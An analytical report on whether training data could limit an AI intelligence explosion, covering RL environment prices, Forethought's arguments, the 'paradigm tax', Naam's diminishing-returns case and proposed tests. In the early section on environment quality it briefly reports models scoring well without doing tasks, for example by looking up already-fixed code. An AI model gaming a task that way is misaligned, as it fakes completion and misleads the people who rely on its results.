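AI companies already spend heavily to fill these gaps. For an Epoch AI article, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and companies that build reinforcement learning environments. A typical product is a copy of a holiday-rental website with hundreds of tasks, such as finding the cheapest two-bedroom flat for certain dates. The table also includes two figures they cite from other companies, one for the simple website copy and one for computation.

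| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task with automatic scoring | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Simple copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| Detailed copy of a product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Contract with a laboratory | Often six or seven figures a quarter |
| Exclusive rights | Four to five times the non-exclusive price |
| Computation used to train a model on one task | About $2,400 |

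In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. At these prices, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks. The computation to train on them would cost between $1.2 billion and $12 billion, more than the tasks themselves.

Barber and Denain's interviewees worried more about quality than price. Models find ways to score well without doing the task, such as by looking up a later version of the code where the bug is already fixed. Builders have to test a task many times to remove such shortcuts. They also have to get the difficulty right, since a model learns nothing from a task it always fails or always completes. Some buyers want at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and may discard a task once the model succeeds about 70% of the time.

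As models improve, companies that build environments need harder tasks and scarcer experts. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds environments for several leading laboratories, told Transformer that his company depends on people skilled at attacking AI systems, and that only a limited number of the best are available to hire. He warned that anyone who tries to expand too quickly will "just produce slop".

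Companies also buy demonstrations. OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models for training. Mercor, which recruits such experts, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 91% of it from companies that build foundation models. It pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (2026), a Chinese-language account of a report by The Information. If Mercor's contractors also earned $150 an hour, those payments would cover 2.7 million hours, or about 2,700 people working full-time for six months.

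That is a small workforce for one of the main suppliers to an industry that spends tens of billions of dollars on computation, so the companies could afford to hire many more experts. By November, investors valued Mercor at $20 billion, according to *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), an announcement by its chief executive. The spending shows that companies can still buy useful data, and that the best models still depend on people to make some of it.

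### Forethought's reply

Forethought disagrees with the sceptics partly because it expects automated researchers to find a learning method that needs no more examples than a person does. Human beings show that this is possible. A network trained to play chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system, used the same learning procedure to master both. Researchers could therefore develop a method on programming and mathematics, test it on something very different, such as accounting software, and keep the versions that work there too.

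With such a method, collecting data on ordinary jobs might not take long. If 1,000 people in a job recorded their screens and surroundings for four months, AI would have more than 300 years of experience to learn from. This works better for jobs whose results appear quickly. Four-month recordings of company directors, for example, would not show how their decisions turned out ten years later.

Companies could also refuse to share their data. Forethought gives the example of a bread company, a butter company and a cheese company that each make $1 a year from sandwiches. If all three sell their data to an AI company, the industry's profit rises from $3 to $9. If only two sell, it rises to $5, but the company that held out can demand $4 of that. At least one company would get $3 or less from a deal among all three, so it would do better to hold out, and the deal could collapse. Forethought still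 expects AI to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion, partly because a company could have an AI trained on its data only for its own use.

Forethought does not expect the amount of data to limit the intelligence explosion itself. Software progress means getting the same ability from less computation and data, and researchers can use the same data in many experiments.

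Data quality is a harder problem. Until now, developers have improved their data mostly by filtering out poor text and paying experts for demonstrations. Once models surpass the best experts, no human can supply demonstrations good enough to learn from, so AI has to produce them. One way is to let a model work on a problem for much longer than usual, train the next model to give the improved answer straight away, and repeat. A researcher interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) suggested doing this with a whole organisation of AI copies and training the next model on their combined work. This approach can work because setting a hard problem and checking the answer are often easier than solving it. But it uses a lot of computation, and Forethought accepts that it would slow progress.

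Limited coverage in training data also causes a problem that Forethought calls a "paradigm tax". Today's models learned about the Transformer from millions of articles, tutorials and programs, as well as from the paper that introduced it. If AI invents a replacement, nobody will have written that kind of material about it yet. AI could then be as good as human researchers at using existing methods but worse than them at using the one it just invented.

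AI could write the missing tutorials and programs itself. But a few papers would not be enough, and training on synthetic data alone often works less well than mixing in some human data. According to a comment on an Epoch AI essay, laboratories will have spent tens of billions of dollars on environments for particular kinds of work by the time AI can automate AI research. A new way of doing research could make some of those environments out of date. However, human researchers have no experience with a new technique either, and thousands of AI copies can practise it at once.

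Forethought concludes that these problems would probably make the explosion take no more than twice as long. It also makes the stronger claim that they would not stop progress from accelerating.

### Does every step slow down equally?

Forethought argues that once AI has passed the best humans, it has to make its own data at every step, which slows each step by about the same proportion. If each step would otherwise have been shorter than the last, it still will be. In Forethought's example, two steps of 4 months and 1 month become 6 months and 1.5 months.

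The table applies several handicaps to steps of 12, 6 and 3 months.

| Data handicap | First step | Second step | Third step | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 6 | 3 | Each step takes half as long as the last |
| 50% longer every time | 18 | 9 | 4.5 | Each step still takes half as long |
| 1.5 times as long, then 2.25, then 3.4 | 18 | 13.5 | 10.1 | Progress accelerates more slowly |
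| 1.5 times as long, then 3, then 6 | 18 | 18 | 18 | Acceleration stops |
| 1.5 times as long, then 4.5, then 13.5 | 18 | 27 | 40.5 | Progress slows down |
| 3 extra months every time | 15 | 9 | 6 | Steps never get shorter than 3 months |

The arithmetic supports Forethought if the handicap is a constant percentage. The three steps take 31.5 months instead of 21, but they still get shorter at the same rate. A growing handicap would cancel the acceleration completely only if it doubled at every step, which is a demanding condition. If it grew by half each time, some acceleration would remain.

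The last row is a bigger problem for Forethought. A fixed three-month wait is 25% of the first step, 50% of the second and 100% of the third, so it matters more as everything else speeds up. Recording people at work or waiting to see what customers do could impose such a wait. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* reaches a similar conclusion mathematically, finding that growth can't approach infinity in a finite time unless the time per feedback loop rapidly approaches zero. Whether data could stop the acceleration therefore depends heavily on whether AI researchers need fresh data from outside the data centre at every step.

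The paradigm tax might grow for a while and then level off. AI's first inventions would resemble existing methods, so human writing would still help. It would help less with later inventions, which would have less in common with anything people had written about, and the tax would stop growing once the writing was no use. Suppose four steps would take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months without the tax, and the tax multiplies those times by 1, 1.5, 3 and 3. The steps would then take 12, 9, 9 and 4.5 months. Because the third step would take as long as the second, an observer might conclude during it that the explosion had failed, even though the fourth step would take half as long.

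A more basic objection is that forecasters may overestimate r. They estimate it from past gains in efficiency, and a large share of those gains came from better data, mostly selected from what people had written. If AI has to construct better data from scratch, each doubling of research may bring a smaller improvement than it used to. A fall in r from 2 to 1 would turn steps of 12, 6 and 3 months into three steps of 12 months, even without a growing handicap. Forethought acknowledges that its forecasts could be too aggressive for this reason, but treats the change as a single slowdown.

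It also considers the opposite possibility, that developers may already be finding data harder to improve as they approach the level of the best experts. Past estimates of r would then include that growing difficulty, and progress could accelerate faster than expected once the difficulty stopped growing. Davidson thinks this less likely. Nobody has measured how the cost of constructing data changes from one generation of models to the next, so an equal handicap at each step is a reasonable but untested assumption.

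### Naam's argument from diminishing returns

Data would matter much less to this debate if research had no tendency to accelerate. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam estimates that the feedback loop from better AI to better research would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If that means r is between 0.1 and 0.2, a 12-month step would be followed by one of 21 or 22 months, even with unlimited data.

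Naam's main evidence comes from OpenAI, whose researchers used 124 times as many tokens per person as before and ran 1.6 times as many experiments. If experiments rise as a fixed power of tokens, the power is about 0.1. In his follow-up essay, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam calculates that with a power of 0.1, doubling the output takes 1,024 times the input. He also finds that adding agents to a hard problem usually brings quickly shrinking gains. By contrast, Forethought's illustrative model assumes that twice as many researchers write twice as many papers.

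The OpenAI figures are weaker evidence than the calculation suggests. Agents spend many tokens on work other than experiments, the supply of chips limits how many experiments anyone can run, and one well-chosen experiment can be worth ten poor ones. But other estimates also point to diminishing returns. In March 2024, Forethought asked five researchers from leading AI companies to imagine 900 times as much research labour. They guessed that progress would be 2 to 20 times as fast, whereas Greenblatt's rule, with computation unchanged, would give about 42 times. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* estimates that accounting for limited computation reduces r about threefold, to below 1.

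After Naam's first essay, METR found that Anthropic's pace had doubled, mostly because of AI. This shows that the loop already has a substantial effect, but not that r is above 1. Anthropic's chips and staff could have grown too, and AI can double the pace of research once without starting an acceleration that continues by itself.

Patel argues, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, that AI research resembles mathematics because in both, a persistent AI system can find many improvements that people have overlooked. This may be the best reply to Naam, who himself expects superhuman results in fields where a computer can check answers and generate unlimited training data. AI research only partly fits that description, because small training runs don't always show what will work at full scale.

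In a note on a paper its researchers wrote with other economists, METR (2026) lists data among several shortages that could cause an acceleration to fade. The researchers don't find the evidence for any of these shortages overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Who pays for new data?

If useful data becomes scarce, laboratories at the frontier are likely to be affected first, because those behind them can distil their models or buy similar tasks later. Non-exclusive tasks cost a fifth to a quarter as much as exclusive ones. Barber and Denain also report that laboratories behind the frontier tend to prefer training on examples of successful work, because large-scale reinforcement learning is difficult to run.

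The suppliers also spread data-making skills. Foody says that developers of open models and large companies are adopting what Mercor built for the frontier laboratories. According to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*, Mercor plans to open an office in Asia next year and wants Chinese AI developers as customers. So a follower can hire some of the same experts through the same firm, even if it can't buy a leader's exclusive tasks.

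The paradigm tax could reverse this advantage. If a leader invents a new method and keeps both the method and the AI-written tutorials secret, followers would have to discover the method and face the tax themselves, using weaker AI. But if the leader sells a model that has learned the method, followers can recover some of that knowledge from its answers.

A data shortage that prevented an explosion in AI progress would also keep followers closer to the frontier. Suppose a follower stays six months behind a leader whose successive steps in capability take 18, 9 and 4.5 months. The follower is a third of a step behind during the first step and more than a whole step behind during the third. If growing data needs keep every step at 18 months, the follower stays a third of a step behind.

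### What would settle the dispute

AI companies hold most of the evidence that could decide between these views, so Forethought's podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) includes a case for making it public. The most direct test of the paradigm tax would compare how well agents do research with a method their company invented in the past few months and how well they do with an equally difficult older one. If agents do much worse with the new method, the tax is real. If the difference grows with each generation of models, Forethought's assumption of an equal handicap is wrong.

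Forethought's view would gain support if companies bought less human-made data and their models kept improving at the same pace. Mercor expects less than a third of its revenue to come from foundation-model companies by 2030, but their share could fall just because other customers buy more, so the amount these companies spend would be better evidence. Forethought's view would also gain support if agents succeeded much more often at building training environments. Their success rate at OpenAI was only 29% in October.

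If Reed is right, models will keep needing new examples for each kind of work. A developer could test this by training successive models only on programming and mathematics, then counting how many examples each needs to learn an unfamiliar job. If that number hardly falls from one model to the next, models are not becoming more efficient learners in the way Forethought expects.

To test Naam's argument, a company could randomly assign its research teams different amounts of AI labour, hold their chips constant and measure how much their models improve. Large gains from extra labour would count against his argument.

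If progress at the frontier slows, the market for data may help explain why. METR found no sign that a data shortage would hold Anthropic back significantly before late 2027. If that is wrong, companies should be bidding up the price of good training tasks, and those that get more of them should improve faster. If progress slows because ideas have become harder to find, buying more tasks would make little difference.
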